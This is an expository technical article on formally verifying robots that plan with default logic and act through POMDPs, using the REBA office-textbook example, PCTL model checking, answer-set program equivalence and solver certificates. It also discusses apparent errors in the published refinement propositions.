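# Verifying robots that plan with logic and act on probabilistic models of sensing and movement

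## What is a robot that plans with logic and acts on probabilities, and what would make it correct?

Some robots decide what to do in two stages. A planner uses logical rules about whole objects and places, such as books and rooms, to produce a short sequence of abstract actions, such as going to the library, picking up the book and coming back. An executor then carries out each action through many small movements and sensor readings, which it chooses using a probabilistic model because wheels can slip and cameras can misread. Verifying such a robot means showing, by mathematical proof or exhaustive computation, that it does what its designers intend. Much of the difficulty comes from the robot's need to keep converting between the planner's true-or-false statements and the executor's probabilities.

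The two stages come from separate traditions. Shakey, a robot from the late 1960s, used explicit knowledge to plan how to move objects between rooms. Probabilistic robotics, which treats position and perception as probabilistic, arrived in the mid-1990s. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023), which gives this history, concludes that explicit knowledge is still not fully central to robotics.

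REBA, a "refinement-based architecture" for robots, attempts to join the traditions with definitions exact enough to support proofs. *KR3* (Zhang, Sridharan and colleagues, 2014) presented the first version at a workshop on non-monotonic reasoning. A conference paper, *Towards an Architecture for Knowledge Representation and Reasoning in Robotics* (Zhang, Sridharan and colleagues, 2014), stated in one sentence that every step in the planner's model has a matching path in the executor's model. A preprint, *REBA* (2015), followed. The journal article *REBA* (Sridharan, Gelfond and colleagues, 2019) turned that sentence into a formal definition and proved that it holds for an example office.

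### The office robot

The example office has four places: an office, a main library, an auxiliary library and a kitchen, with open doors between them. One robot works there. Someone asks it to bring a particular textbook to the office, but nobody has told it where the book is.

A fluent is a property of the world that can change. The fluents in this task are where the robot is, where the textbook is, and whether the robot is holding the textbook. A state gives every fluent a value. The planner describes the world with an abstract model, which is a set of rules about fluents and actions. Moving to a place puts the robot there. Grasping the book puts it in the robot's hand. A held book is always where the robot is, and the robot can only grasp a book that is in the same place as it is. Together these rules define a transition diagram, a graph whose nodes are the possible states and whose arrows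 are actions leading from one state to another. With one robot, one book and four places, the graph has 20 nodes. The robot's hand is empty in 16 of them (four places for the robot times four for the book). In the other four, the robot is holding the book, so both are in the same place.

The executor uses a detailed model of the same office, in which each room is divided into grid cells. With four cells per room, as in Sridharan and colleagues' simulations, the office has 16 cells, and counting states as before gives 272.

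The robot goes to a sensible room first because of a default, a rule that holds unless there is evidence of an exception. The office model has three defaults about textbooks, in order of preference: textbooks are typically in the main library; failing that, in the auxiliary library; and failing that, in the office, because someone has checked them out. In *REBA-KRL*, Sridharan contrasts the default "textbooks are usually in the library" with the report "I am 90% certain I saw the robotics book in the office". The default has no probability attached and is general knowledge with a few exceptions that nobody has listed, while the report is a measurement whose error rate a designer can estimate by experiment.

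To reason with defaults, the planner combines the rules, the defaults and a history of past actions and observations into one logic program. An answer set is a consistent set of conclusions that the program supports. With an empty history, every answer set places the textbook in the main library at step 0. If the history includes an observation that the book was not there at step 0, the answer sets place it in the auxiliary library instead. This kind of logic is called non-monotonic because a new premise can remove an old conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. For planning, the program also receives the goal and a free choice of action at each future step. Its answer sets then contain entries of the form `occurs(action, step)`, which form the plan when read in order.

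### One cycle of planning, acting and replanning

The first plan has four actions: move to the main library, grasp the textbook, move to the office, and put the textbook down. A controller sends them to the executor one at a time.

For each action the controller first cuts the detailed model down to the relevant part. When the robot is to grasp the textbook in the main library, only the cells of that library matter as positions for the robot and the book, which leaves 20 states out of the 272. From this part the controller builds a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for choosing actions when both outcomes and observations are uncertain. A POMDP lists states, actions and observations, and adds three functions:

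- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′.
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.
- R is the reward for each step. In the example that Sridharan and colleagues work through, an ordinary action costs 1, stopping with the book in hand earns 100, and stopping without it costs 100.

The robot never sees the state itself. It keeps a belief state, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, which in REBA normally starts out uniform. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

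b′(s′) = η · O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

The sum is the probability of s′ after the action and before the observation. The factor O weights it by how well s′ fits the sensor reading, and η rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The worked example uses a room with two cells, 0 and 1. Suppose the robot is certainly in cell 0 and tries to move to cell 1. The move works with probability 0.85, so the belief in cell 1 is now 0.85. A sensor that is right 95% of the time then reads "cell 1". The two products are 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.8075 for cell 1 and 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075 for cell 0, so the new belief in cell 1 is about 0.99. A reading of "cell 0" would have cut it to about 0.23.

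Solving the POMDP yields a policy, a function from belief states to actions that is intended to maximize expected total reward. The executor looks up the action for the current belief state, performs it, updates the belief state and repeats until the policy selects the action "finish". This happens when one state has become very probable, or when none has after several attempts. The second case counts as a failure of the abstract action.

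The next step is the commitment, in which the controller takes a statement to which the executor assigns a high probability and passes it to the planner as certain. Zhang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.85 for the location of an object. The 2019 article mentions "> 0.9" in one place and, in another, 0.8 as a point at which to stop acting. These values are design choices and don't follow from any theorem.

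In the textbook task, the robot reaches the main library and commits to being there. The grasp goes wrong. The robot checks every cell for the book, and every check is negative. From these results the controller infers that the book is not in the main library and adds that to the history at step 2. The camera may have missed the book, but the history cannot record that possibility.

The new entry contradicts the first default, because nothing has moved the textbook and it would still be in the main library if it had been there at step 0. The planner treats this book as an exception to the first default, falls back on the next one, and concludes that the book was in the auxiliary library at step 0. It then plans to move to the auxiliary library, grasp the textbook, move to the office, and put it down. This time each action succeeds. Sridharan and colleagues report a trial in a university building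 in which a wheeled robot did the same, searching the main library without success and then finding the book in the auxiliary library.

### Why designers link two formalisms

A single language for logic and probability would remove the boundary between the two kinds of reasoning. Several such languages exist, including Markov logic networks, which attach weights to logical formulas, and P-log, which assigns probabilities to answer sets. Sridharan and colleagues do not use them because reasoning in a unified language is slow and some everyday knowledge has no obvious probability.

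A world with m fluents, each with k possible values, has up to kᵐ states. In 2019, the best POMDP solvers could handle a few hundred states when both movement and sensing were unreliable. The toy office with one textbook is already near that limit, with 272 states, and adding a second textbook takes it past 4,000. To act quickly enough, the robot therefore cuts down the set of states it considers before each action. This works only because a planner has already settled which room and which book matter.

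Sridharan and colleagues tested the claim about numbers directly by comparing REBA with a purely probabilistic robot that received the defaults as probabilities, for instance "textbooks are in the library with probability 0.9". In simulations where objects were never in their default places, that robot succeeded less often and needed more actions as the assigned probability increased. When the probability matched the true frequency, its success rate came close to REBA's. Accurate probabilities would therefore work nearly as well as defaults, so the experiment doesn't prove that defaults can't be expressed as probabilities. But accurate probabilities take time to collect and become outdated when people change their habits. In 15 paired trials on the physical robot, a purely probabilistic planner took on average 1.64 times as long as REBA to deliver an object. Sridharan and colleagues designed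 REBA, ran all these comparisons themselves, and built the baselines.

Linking a logical planner to a separate probabilistic model makes it harder to prove the robot correct. A unified language has one definition of truth for everything the robot computes, while a linked design has two, and neither covers the commitment step between them. A theorem about the planner therefore applies to the robot only if someone also proves something about the link. Sridharan and colleagues acknowledge that roboticists often give up expressive power or correctness guarantees for speed.

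### What "correct" could mean

Sridharan and colleagues promise "a path for proving correctness" of a robot's software components. "Correctness" covers at least six separate claims about the office robot.

1. Plan correctness: in the abstract model, the plan leads from the state that the planner takes to be the current one to a state in which the textbook is in the office.
2. Faithfulness: whenever the abstract model contains a step such as "move from the office to the kitchen", some sequence of small actions in the detailed model brings it about. REBA's formal version of this is refinement.
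3. Probable success: the robot gets the textbook to the office with probability at least p, perhaps within a time limit.
4. Safety: the robot stays out of certain states altogether, or enters them with a probability below some very small limit.
5. Justified failure reports: the robot reports failure only when the goal is out of reach.
6. True beliefs: what the robot has committed to is in fact so, and its probabilities match the frequencies with which things happen.

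A robot can satisfy some of these and violate others. The first plan in the textbook task was correct in the abstract model but useless in the building. A plan is correct only for the starting state it assumes, and the planner, which had only a default for the book's location, wrongly assumed the book was in the main library.

Faithfulness has a different limit. It guarantees that a path of small actions exists, but a designer can't tell from this how often the robot will reach the end of the path. The guarantee would hold even if each move between cells worked only one time in a hundred.

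A robot that will probably complete its task may still do something unsafe on the way. Suppose a wheeled robot works on a floor with a staircase. Sridharan and colleagues suggest that designers give a large negative reward to movements that take the robot near the stairs. But a policy that maximises expected reward could still take the robot there if the reward for delivery is high enough to outweigh a small risk of falling. A safety claim needs a bound on the probability of reaching the stairs, which a penalty does not provide.

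Failure reports matter because someone acts on them. Suppose the robot has already seen that the textbook is not in the office. Its camera then misses the book in the main library, and it finds nothing in the auxiliary library or the kitchen. The history now excludes all four places, so the logic program has no answer set and the robot has no plan. It reports failure even though the book is on its usual shelf in the main library. Sridharan and colleagues claim that, under their control loop, the robot ends in a goal state "with high probability" if the goal is achievable and reports failure "with high probability" if it is not. This claim covers failure reports as well as success, but they do not give a value for the probability.

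The last claim, about what the robot believes, matters because the robot can follow every rule of its reasoning and still wrongly conclude that its goal is met. Suppose a textbook is missing from both libraries, and the robot has not yet looked for it in the office, where it is supposed to deliver the book. The third default then places the book in the office, so the goal already holds in the abstract model. An empty plan achieves the goal, and the robot could report success without looking, even though the person who asked for the book doesn't have it.

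### Proofs, model checking and a notation for probable success

The two main ways to establish claims like these are theorem proving and model checking. In theorem proving, a person or a program derives the claim step by step from definitions and assumptions. The result can cover infinitely many cases, such as every office that a given set of rules can describe. The REBA article gives pen-and-paper proofs. In model checking, a program explores the reachable states of one particular model to decide whether it satisfies a specification, which is a precise statement of the desired behaviour. This requires little ingenuity from the user once the model exists, but the answer applies only to that model.

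Probabilistic model checking does the same for models that contain chance. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace it to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to establish that randomised algorithms were correct. General-purpose tools such as PRISM and Storm are now mature, and one analysis of the Bluetooth protocol built models with more than ten billion states. The office has only 272 states, but that count understates the problem because the robot chooses its actions by its belief state, and a probability can take any value between 0 and 1. Even the room with two cells has infinitely many possible belief states.

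Specifications for such tools often use probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Hansson and Jonsson proposed it in 1994 for Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. Other researchers soon extended it to models that also include choices between actions. In these models, a formula normally has to hold for every way of making those choices, unless the designer has fixed a policy.

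A PCTL formula starts from basic facts about a state, joined by "and", "or" and "not" (written ¬). To these it adds expressions of the form P≥p [ ψ ], where ψ is a condition on a whole path, that is, on one possible future. The expression is true in a state when the paths that start there and satisfy ψ have a total probability of at least p. Writing P≤p instead sets an upper limit. The usual path conditions are these:

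- F φ: at some point on the path, φ holds. F≤k φ requires this within k steps.
- G φ: φ holds at every point on the path.
- φ₁ U φ₂ (read "until"): φ₂ holds at some point, and φ₁ holds at every point before that.

The room with two cells provides a formula small enough to check by hand:

`P≥0.95 [ F≤2 in_cell_1 ]`

Suppose the robot starts in cell 0 and keeps trying to move to cell 1, and each attempt fails with probability 0.15. The first two attempts both fail with probability 0.15² = 0.0225, so the robot reaches cell 1 within two steps with probability 0.9775. This is above the formula's threshold of 0.95, so the formula is true. It would be false with a threshold of 0.99. A third attempt would raise the probability to about 0.997. A model checker does this kind of arithmetic for every state of a large model, usually by solving systems of equations.

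The whole task, with the staircase added, needs the until operator:

`P≥0.9 [ ¬near_stairs U delivered ]`

This formula is true if, with probability at least 0.9, the robot delivers the textbook and stays away from the stairs until it has done so. It combines success and safety in one requirement, but designers would also want to specify them separately, because the remaining tenth of the probability covers every kind of failure, from a missed delivery to a fall down the stairs. Someone who accepts a failed delivery one time in ten will not accept a fall that often. The stairs therefore need a separate formula with a far smaller limit. That formula has to use F or G, since the until condition doesn't restrict what the robot does after delivery.

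The basic facts in both formulas describe the state of the modelled world. Claims about what the robot believes or when it reports failure need a larger model whose states also record the robot's commitments and reports. Without those records, a formula cannot compare "the history excludes the main library" with "the book is in the main library".

### Where an error can enter

*Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (2020) names three causes of wrong conclusions in a robot that reasons with defaults: incomplete knowledge, noisy sensors, and a threshold for commitment that is too low. Non-monotonic reasoning helps such a robot recover from all three while it is running. Other errors date from the design, and more reasoning with the same models will not reveal them. For the office robot the list looks like this:

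- The abstract rules can be wrong. The office model assumes that the doors are always open.
- The designer supplies the statements that tie cells to rooms. If one of the main library's cells is missing from them, "not in any cell" no longer implies "not in the library".
- The probabilities in T and O come from trials in a training phase, and may not fit the building, the lighting or the floor where the robot later works.
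- The POMDP solver is approximate, so the policy may fall short of the best one.
- A commitment can put a false statement into the history as certain.
- The software for recognising objects and tracking the robot's position can fail in ways for which the function O has no entry.
- The program can differ from the mathematics. Sridharan and colleagues translated their action rules into a logic program by hand. In their printed listing for the room with two cells, stopping with the book in hand earns 100 in cell 1 and costs 100 in cell 0, although their text promises the reward whenever the robot holds the book.
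- The goal can miss what people want. A textbook on the office floor, behind the door, is in the office.

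## Can a planner that relies on default rules be proved correct?

A planner that relies on default rules can be proved correct in a limited sense. *REBA* proves two propositions about its planner. Proposition 1 is that every course of past events the planner reconstructs from its history obeys the rules of the abstract model. Proposition 2 is that the planner finds exactly the action sequences that reach the goal from at least one state it considers possible. Both propositions are about a logic program that Sridharan and colleagues define on paper. The proofs' value for the office robot depends on whether that program handles defaults and observations properly and whether the robot's software matches it.

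### Writing the abstract model as a logic program

Sridharan and colleagues write the abstract model in ALd, an action language, which is a small formal language for describing what actions do and when they are possible. Three kinds of statement make up most of the office model:

- A causal law gives the effect of an action: `move(R, P) causes loc(R) = P`.
- A state constraint holds in every state: `loc(B) = P if loc(R) = P, in_hand(R, B)`. A held book is therefore wherever the robot is.
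- An executability condition rules an action out: `impossible grasp(R, B) if loc(R) = P1, loc(B) = P2, P1 ≠ P2`.

None of these statements specifies what stays the same. ALd handles this with inertia, the rule that every basic fluent keeps its value unless something changes it. For example, a textbook on a library shelf stays there when the robot moves to the kitchen. A designer can also add defined fluents, whose values follow from those of other fluents.

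To compute with the model, the planner needs each statement as a rule with numbered time steps. `val(F, Y, I)` means that fluent F has value Y at step I, and the arrow ← means "if". The law for moving and the general rule for inertia become:

`val(loc(R), P, I+1) ← occurs(move(R, P), I)`

`val(F, Y, I+1) ← val(F, Y, I), not ¬val(F, Y, I+1)`

¬p means that p is false, while `not p` means only that the program cannot derive p. The inertia rule therefore carries a value forward unless the program can derive that it changed.

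Circular definitions can leave the values of fluents undetermined. For example, if a designer defines f as true whenever g is false, and g as true whenever f is false, the rules don't determine which of them is true, and under ALd's definitions the model has no states. Both propositions exclude these cases by requiring the model to be well-founded, meaning that the basic fluents, together with fixed facts such as which rooms adjoin, always determine the defined fluents uniquely. A model is guaranteed to be well-founded if no chain of dependencies leads from a defined fluent to its own negation, a simpler condition that a program can test and that the office model meets.

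REBA records the defaults and their order of preference in the history, alongside actions and observations. The defaults describe only the initial state (step 0), and beliefs about later steps follow from that state through causal laws and inertia.

### How the program withdraws a default

If an observation contradicts the consequences of a default, an ordinary logic program may have no answer set, and then the planner can conclude nothing. REBA therefore uses CR-Prolog, a language that adds reserve rules for such emergencies. Let d1, d2 and d3 be the textbook defaults for the main library, the auxiliary library and the office. The atom `ab(d1(X))` means that d1 is "abnormal" for book X, so that it does not apply. Four rules do most of the work:

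- The default rule is `val(loc(X), main_library, 0) ← textbook(X), not ab(d1(X))`. A textbook starts in the main library unless d1 is abnormal for it.
- The consistency-restoring rule is `ab(d1(X)) +← textbook(X)`. The plus sign marks a rule that the solver may use only when the program has no answer set without such rules.
- The preference rule is `ab(D2) ← prefer(D1, D2), val(body(D1), 0), not ab(D1)`. As long as a preferred default applies, this rule switches off the less preferred ones.
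- The "reality check" is `← val(F, Y1, I), obs(F = Y2, I), Y1 ≠ Y2`. A rule with nothing before the arrow is a prohibition. No answer set may give a fluent one value when the robot has observed another.

When the ordinary rules have no answer set, the solver adds the smallest number of consistency-restoring rules that produces one. It therefore always chooses one exception over two, even if the single exception is much less likely in the actual building.

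Suppose the history contains a single observation, that the textbook was not in the main library at step 1. Like the planner in the textbook task, the program then falls back on d2, which takes it five steps.

1. With no default withdrawn, d1 places the book in the main library at step 0.
2. No recorded action moved the book, so inertia keeps it there at step 1.
3. This contradicts the observation, and the ordinary rules have no answer set.
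4. The solver looks for a single default to withdraw. Withdrawing d2 or d3 changes nothing, because d1 still applies. Withdrawing d1 removes the contradiction.
5. With d1 gone, the preference rule no longer switches off d2, which places the book in the auxiliary library at step 0. Inertia keeps it there at step 1.

If the robot had also established at step 1 that the book was in neither the auxiliary library nor the office, the solver would have withdrawn all three defaults, leaving only the kitchen.

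The reality check printed in *REBA* does not produce the contradiction in step 3, because it covers only observations that a fluent has a particular value. Here the robot has observed that a fluent does not have a particular value, so the example also needs the rule `← val(F, Y, I), obs(F ≠ Y, I)`. Without it, the program still concludes that the book is in the main library at step 1, despite the observation.

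### What the two propositions guarantee

An answer set of the combined program gives every fluent a value at every step up to the present. Proposition 1 guarantees that, for any well-founded model and any history, the resulting sequence of states and actions is a path in the transition diagram. The planner therefore never explains an observation with an event that the abstract rules forbid, such as a book changing rooms on its own.

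The proof first removes the bookkeeping, such as observations and abnormal defaults, from the program's answer set. It shows that the rest is an answer set of a simpler program, which contains the action rules, one complete initial state and the actions performed. It then proceeds by induction over time steps. Rules about step k+1 depend on step k but not the reverse, so a standard theorem about splitting logic programs allows the last step to be treated separately. The part of the answer set for that step is an answer set of the program that defines a single transition, so it is an arrow in the diagram, and the arrows together form a path. The proof needs well-foundedness to show that the values at each step form a genuine state.

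This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because Sridharan and colleagues define a "model" of a history as a path that comes from an answer set of this same program. They do not prove separately that the path agrees with the observations. If a designer leaves out the companion to the reality check, Proposition 1 still holds, and the planner continues to infer that the book is in a room where the robot has just failed to find it.

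Proposition 2 covers planning with a model, a history, a goal and a horizon h, which limits the length of plans. The model must be both well-founded and deterministic. An action sequence shorter than h is then a solution exactly when some answer set of the planning program contains it, as `occurs` entries from the current step onward. So the planner returns only sequences that work in the model from some possible state, and it can find every such sequence shorter than h.

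Determinism matters because if a grasp could either succeed or fail in the abstract model, some answer set would include the successful grasp, and a sequence that works only with luck would count as a plan. The horizon matters for negative answers because failing to find a plan rules out only plans shorter than h. This is a mild restriction in the office with one textbook, which has 20 states. A shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so it has at most 19 actions, and a horizon of 20 is enough to determine whether a plan exists.

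The proof splits the planning program at the present moment. The rules up to that moment reconstruct the past and, by Proposition 1, yield possible current states. The remaining rules form an ordinary planning program that starts from one of these states. A theorem in a 2014 textbook by Gelfond and Kahl shows that the answer sets of such a program match the plans.

The split is valid only if planning cannot alter the reconstruction of the past. When the goal is out of reach within the horizon, the program has no answer set, and the solver may withdraw defaults. It could then assume that the book is in a more convenient room. To prevent this, Sridharan and colleagues add a constraint that caps the number of abnormal defaults at m, the number of withdrawals that the history alone requires.

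As printed, the constraint fails. Before the robot has looked for the book, the history requires no withdrawals, so m is 0. But because d1 applies, the preference rule marks d2 and d3 as abnormal, and with two abnormal defaults the constraint rejects every plan. The article also gives a method for computing m that counts all abnormal defaults and returns 2, which is too high. Sridharan and colleagues suggest searching for plans of length 1 first and then for longer ones. No single action fetches a book from the main library, so the solver may withdraw d1 and d2, which again makes two abnormal defaults. The remaining default places the book in the office, where the goal already holds. The proof of Proposition 2 does not address this problem because it assumes, in a parenthesis, that every answer set for the past satisfies the constraint.

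Both slips are easy to repair. The constraint should count only defaults that a consistency-restoring rule has withdrawn. The robot's successful trials suggest that its code behaves differently from the printed rules, which is reassuring about the robot but means that the proofs are about a different program from the one that ran.

### Plans that work from one possible state

Proposition 2 requires a plan that works from at least one possible current state. *REBA* calls this a possible plan, whereas a conformant plan works from all of them. When the history leaves only one possible state, the two kinds of plan are the same.

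Suppose the building had a fifth place, a storeroom, and the robot had already ruled out both libraries and the office. The book could then be in the kitchen or the storeroom. Going to the kitchen, grasping the book and returning to the office is a correct plan under Proposition 2. The same plan with the storeroom in place of the kitchen is also correct, even though one of the two plans must fail.

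Requiring a conformant plan would not help. The robot cannot grasp a book that isn't in the same room, so it has to go and look for the book. No fixed sequence of actions works in both cases, and the planner would return no plan. A conformant plan also only has to work from the states that the defaults allow. At the start of the original task, the defaults place the textbook in the main library in every possible state, so even a conformant plan could ignore the auxiliary library.

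A more useful guarantee for a planner with defaults would cover the whole cycle of planning, looking and replanning. If the book stays where it is and every observation is correct, each failed search eliminates one place, so the robot finds the book after searching at most four places. Neither proposition proves this. The argument depends on correct observations because the planner cannot reject a wrong one. The program treats observations at step 0 as true and enforces later ones through the reality check, and no consistency-restoring rule can withdraw either kind.

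### Checking the program on the robot

The robot runs a program translated by hand into SPARC, a version of CR-Prolog in which every object has a declared type. Verification tools for answer set programs can catch some errors in such translations. *Anthem 2.0* (Fandinno, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that tries to prove that two programs are equivalent, or that a program meets a specification written in first-order logic.

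For a robot, the most useful relation is external equivalence, which means two programs give the same output for every input the designer permits. One program could be a plain encoding of the action rules, which people can inspect, and the other could be the faster version the robot runs.

Anthem converts each program into its completion, a set of first-order formulas in which "p if q" becomes "p if and only if q". It then passes the formulas to Vampire, an automatic theorem prover. When facts can support themselves, the completion may allow solutions that are not answer sets of the program. The one-rule program "p if p" has a single answer set, in which p is false, but its completion, "p if and only if p", also allows p to be true. For external equivalence, anthem therefore accepts only "tight" programs, in which no predicate depends on itself through a chain of rules without negation.

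Inertia violates this condition, because the location of a book depends on its earlier location. *Verification of Locally Tight Programs* (2022) uses a weaker condition, that no individual fact supports itself. Inertia meets it because the book's location at step 3 depends on its location at step 2, and so on back to step 0, so the completion is accurate. Anthem has no test for the weaker condition, so the user must prove it by hand before switching off the tightness check. Fandinno and colleagues tried this on two programs that encode inertia in different ways. Anthem found no proof that they were equivalent within five minutes. Once the researchers supplied a single lemma for it to prove by induction over time steps, it proved the programs equivalent for every horizon in about 8 seconds. Potassco, the project that publishes anthem, warns in its manual that programs may still be equivalent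 when anthem reports "Failure!".

Anthem cannot yet verify REBA's full planning program. It does not support consistency-restoring rules or aggregates such as the count of abnormal defaults. The office model also contains the rule `next_to(P1, P2) if next_to(P2, P1)`, which creates a genuine loop of support, so a designer would have to replace it with a list of facts. Anthem could probably handle the causal laws and inertia after some rewriting, but not the treatment of defaults, where both printed slips occur. Fandinno and colleagues plan to add counting. *SM-based Semantics for Answer Set Programs Containing Conditional Literals and Arithmetic* (2025) develops the theory for conditional literals, another missing feature.

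Anthem's proofs depend on Vampire, which has around 200 inference rules. *Lean on Vampire Proofs (Short Paper)* (2026) describes an extension that exports Vampire's proofs to Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step independently. The extension covers a core set of the rules.

### Checking the solver's answers

Even if the program is correct, the robot relies on a solver to compute its answer sets correctly. A simple simulator can catch a wrong plan by stepping through it and testing whether it reaches the goal, but a wrong "no answer set" result is harder to catch because there is no plan to inspect. The planner constantly relies on such negative results to justify withdrawing a default, trying a longer plan or reporting failure.

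Solvers sometimes return wrong results. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) found that clasp, the search component of the widely used solver clingo, returned "unsatisfiable" for a program with two answer sets. The same defect also produced wrong optima. Programs that go through clingo's usual front end did not trigger it, and the maintainers fixed it within days of the report.

To make negative answers checkable, Philipp had AI agents modify clingo so that it writes a certificate for each answer. For "no answer set", the certificate is a list of small steps that ends in a contradiction. Most steps can be confirmed from earlier ones by a simple logical check, and special steps rule out groups of facts that could support only each other. A separate checker then checks the list without doing any search. The agents wrote two checkers, with machine-checked proofs that an accepted certificate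 implies a correct answer, and a human reviewed only the specifications. In 15,693 runs of clingo with certificates switched on, both checkers accepted 15,662 certificates, and the other 31 runs produced no valid certificate.

The certificates can also show that an answer set is optimal. This is useful for defaults, because finding the fewest defaults to withdraw is an optimisation problem that a designer can express in clingo's language. Once the current state is fixed, the designer could instead use a classical planner for the planning that follows. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) describes checkable certificates that such a planner's solution is optimal.

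Philipp's checkers start from the program after grounding, the step that replaces each rule containing variables with separate copies for particular robots, books and rooms. They do not check that the grounder's output is correct. If the grounder dropped the copy of d2 for one textbook, both checkers could still accept every certificate, and the robot would never infer that this book was in the auxiliary library. *Towards a Certifying Grounder* (Van Caudenberg, Cantero et al., 2026) describes a grounder that produces certificates, but it works on a fragment of first-order logic, not on answer set programs. According to the paper, clingo currently provides no certificates for grounding.

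## When is a detailed model faithful to the abstract model it refines?

A plan that is correct in the abstract model is useful only if the executor can carry out each of its actions. *REBA* expresses this requirement as refinement, a relation between the two models. Roughly, the detailed model refines the abstract one if both allow the same situations at the level of rooms, and if each abstract action has a sequence of small actions that carries it out. Sridharan and colleagues define a weak version, which ignores what the robot can observe, and a strong version, which includes it. Proposition 3 states that the detailed office model satisfies the weak version, and Proposition 4 states that it satisfies the strong one. As printed, however, the weak definition is too strict, and the office model does not satisfy it. The strong version holds after a few repairs.

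### From rooms to cells

*REBA* calls an action or fluent concrete if the robot can perform or observe it directly, and abstract if it cannot. A wheeled robot cannot get from one room to another in a single step, so moving to a room is abstract, while moving to a neighbouring cell is concrete. The designer builds the detailed model in five steps:

1. Keep the abstract vocabulary, including `loc(X) = P` for "X is in room P".
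2. Add the cells, with a fact `component(C, P)` for each cell C of room P.
3. Add a starred version of everything that the cells affect: `loc*(X) = C`, `next_to*(C1, C2)` and `move*(R, C)`.
4. Rewrite the rules for cells. For example, `move*(R, C) causes loc*(R) = C`. The robot can only move to a neighbouring cell, and can only grasp a book that is in its own cell.
5. Add bridge axioms, which derive facts about rooms from facts about cells.

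The office needs two bridge axioms. The first derives a thing's room from its cell:

`loc(X) = P if component(C, P), loc*(X) = C`

The second derives `next_to` for rooms, making room A next to room B if some cell of A is next to some cell of B.

Suppose c1 and c2 are cells of the office, c5 and c6 are cells of the kitchen, and a door joins c2 to c5. The robot moves from c2 to c5 holding the textbook. The causal law implies that the robot is then in c5, a state constraint implies that the book it holds is there too, and the first bridge axiom implies that both are in the kitchen.

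Every detailed state therefore contains a description of the office in terms of rooms. A detailed state δ extends an abstract state σ if this description is exactly σ. With four cells per room, 16 detailed states extend "the robot is in the office, the book is in the kitchen, and the hand is empty". Only four extend "the robot is in the kitchen, holding the book", because the robot and the book must share a cell.

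### Weak refinement

Write δ|H for the part of a detailed state δ that uses the abstract vocabulary. The detailed model is a weak refinement of the abstract model (Definition 9) if three conditions hold:

1. Every detailed state makes sense in terms of rooms: for every δ, δ|H is an abstract state.
2. Every abstract state has a detailed version: for every σ there is a δ with δ|H = σ.
3. Every abstract action has a detailed path: for every arrow from σ₁ to σ₂, every δ₁ extending σ₁ and every δ₂ extending σ₂, a path of concrete actions leads from δ₁ to δ₂, and every state on it extends σ₁ or σ₂.

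Checking the first two conditions can reveal mistakes in the map. If the designer forgets the `component` fact for one library cell, no bridge axiom determines the room of anything in that cell. The detailed model then also allows a state in which the robot holds the book in that cell, the robot's room is the office, and the book's room is the kitchen. No abstract state allows this, so the detailed model is not a refinement.

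The printed bridge axiom for `next_to` causes a milder problem of the same kind. Since c1 and c2 are neighbouring cells of the office, the axiom makes the office next to itself, a fact the abstract model does not list. Requiring the two rooms to be different fixes this. The error is harmless in practice because the rules already forbid the robot from moving to the room it is in.

None of the conditions involves comparing either model with the building. Suppose every room adjoins every other, and the designer swaps the labels of the kitchen and the main library in all the `component` facts. The robot then looks for textbooks in the kitchen, even though the detailed model satisfies the conditions exactly as well as before.

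The path condition works as intended when the robot carries the book from the office to the kitchen. The robot can go from c1 through c2 and c5 to c6. States c1 and c2 extend "in the office, holding the book", and c5 and c6 extend "in the kitchen, holding the book". The restriction on intermediate states excludes taking a detour through the library or putting the book down on the way.

The same holds for grasping. Suppose the robot is in c5 and the book is in c6. The robot moves to c6, grasps the book, and carries it back to c5 if the chosen end state has both of them there. Every state before the grasp extends the abstract start state, and every state after it extends the abstract end state.

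But the condition fails when the robot moves to another room with an empty hand. Suppose it moves from the office to the kitchen, where the book is. One detailed start state has the book in c5, and one detailed end state has it in c6. The book is in the kitchen in both states, so Definition 9 requires a path between them. The robot would have to pick up the book to shift it, but a state in which it holds the book extends neither the abstract start state nor the abstract end state, so there is no permitted path.

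Proposition 3, read literally, is therefore false even for an office with one textbook. If every room has a door to every other, the abstract model has 68 arrows, and all 48 arrows for moves with an empty hand fail. A second textbook makes grasping and carrying fail as well, because that book can lie in different cells at the start and the end. The problem does not appear in the printed proof because the proof covers only a move between rooms and includes only the robot's cell.

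One way to repair the definition is to require a path to at least one detailed end state instead of all of them. Another is to keep "every" but consider only end states in which the things the action does not affect are still in their original cells. The second repair preserves more of the original guarantee, since the robot can still reach any cell of the kitchen. That guarantee matters for deliveries, where a designer may care which part of the office the book ends up in.

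For a small office, a program could test the repaired condition by brute force. For each abstract arrow, it would search only the detailed states that extend the arrow's two ends, at most 32 states with one textbook and four cells per room. The same search would have found the fault in the printed version.

### Adding what the robot can observe

Weak refinement would hold even for a robot with no sensors. To carry out a plan, the robot also has to find out whether an action has worked and whether the book is in the room. *REBA* therefore adds a theory of observations to the detailed model.

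The theory introduces test actions. A robot in cell C can test whether an object X is in C. The test changes nothing physical, but a new fluent records its result as true or false. Until the robot has tested a cell for X, the value is undetermined. Inertia preserves a result until a later test changes it. Further rules turn results about cells into results about rooms:

- If the robot has found X in a cell, it has observed X in that cell's room.
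- While the room's value is undetermined and at least one of its cells is untested, X may still be in the room.
- If X can no longer be in the room, the room's value becomes false.
- Observing X in one place makes the value false for every other place.

The robot has to test every cell of a four-cell kitchen to establish that the book isn't there, but one positive test is enough to establish that it is.

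The last rule must cover cells as well as rooms. Otherwise, the positive result from the library cell where the robot found the book would persist after delivery and contradict a positive test in the office.

The printed rules also allow the robot to rule out a room that it has not searched. The room's value is a basic fluent, so inertia should keep it undetermined until the search is complete. But the value "false" can support itself, because the rule that X may still be in the room applies only when the room's value is undetermined. If the value is false, the program derives that X cannot be in the room, which makes the value false. After the robot's first action, the rules therefore allow each unsearched room's value to be either still undetermined or already false. A designer can prevent this by computing the room's value from its cells alone, without inertia.

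### Strong refinement

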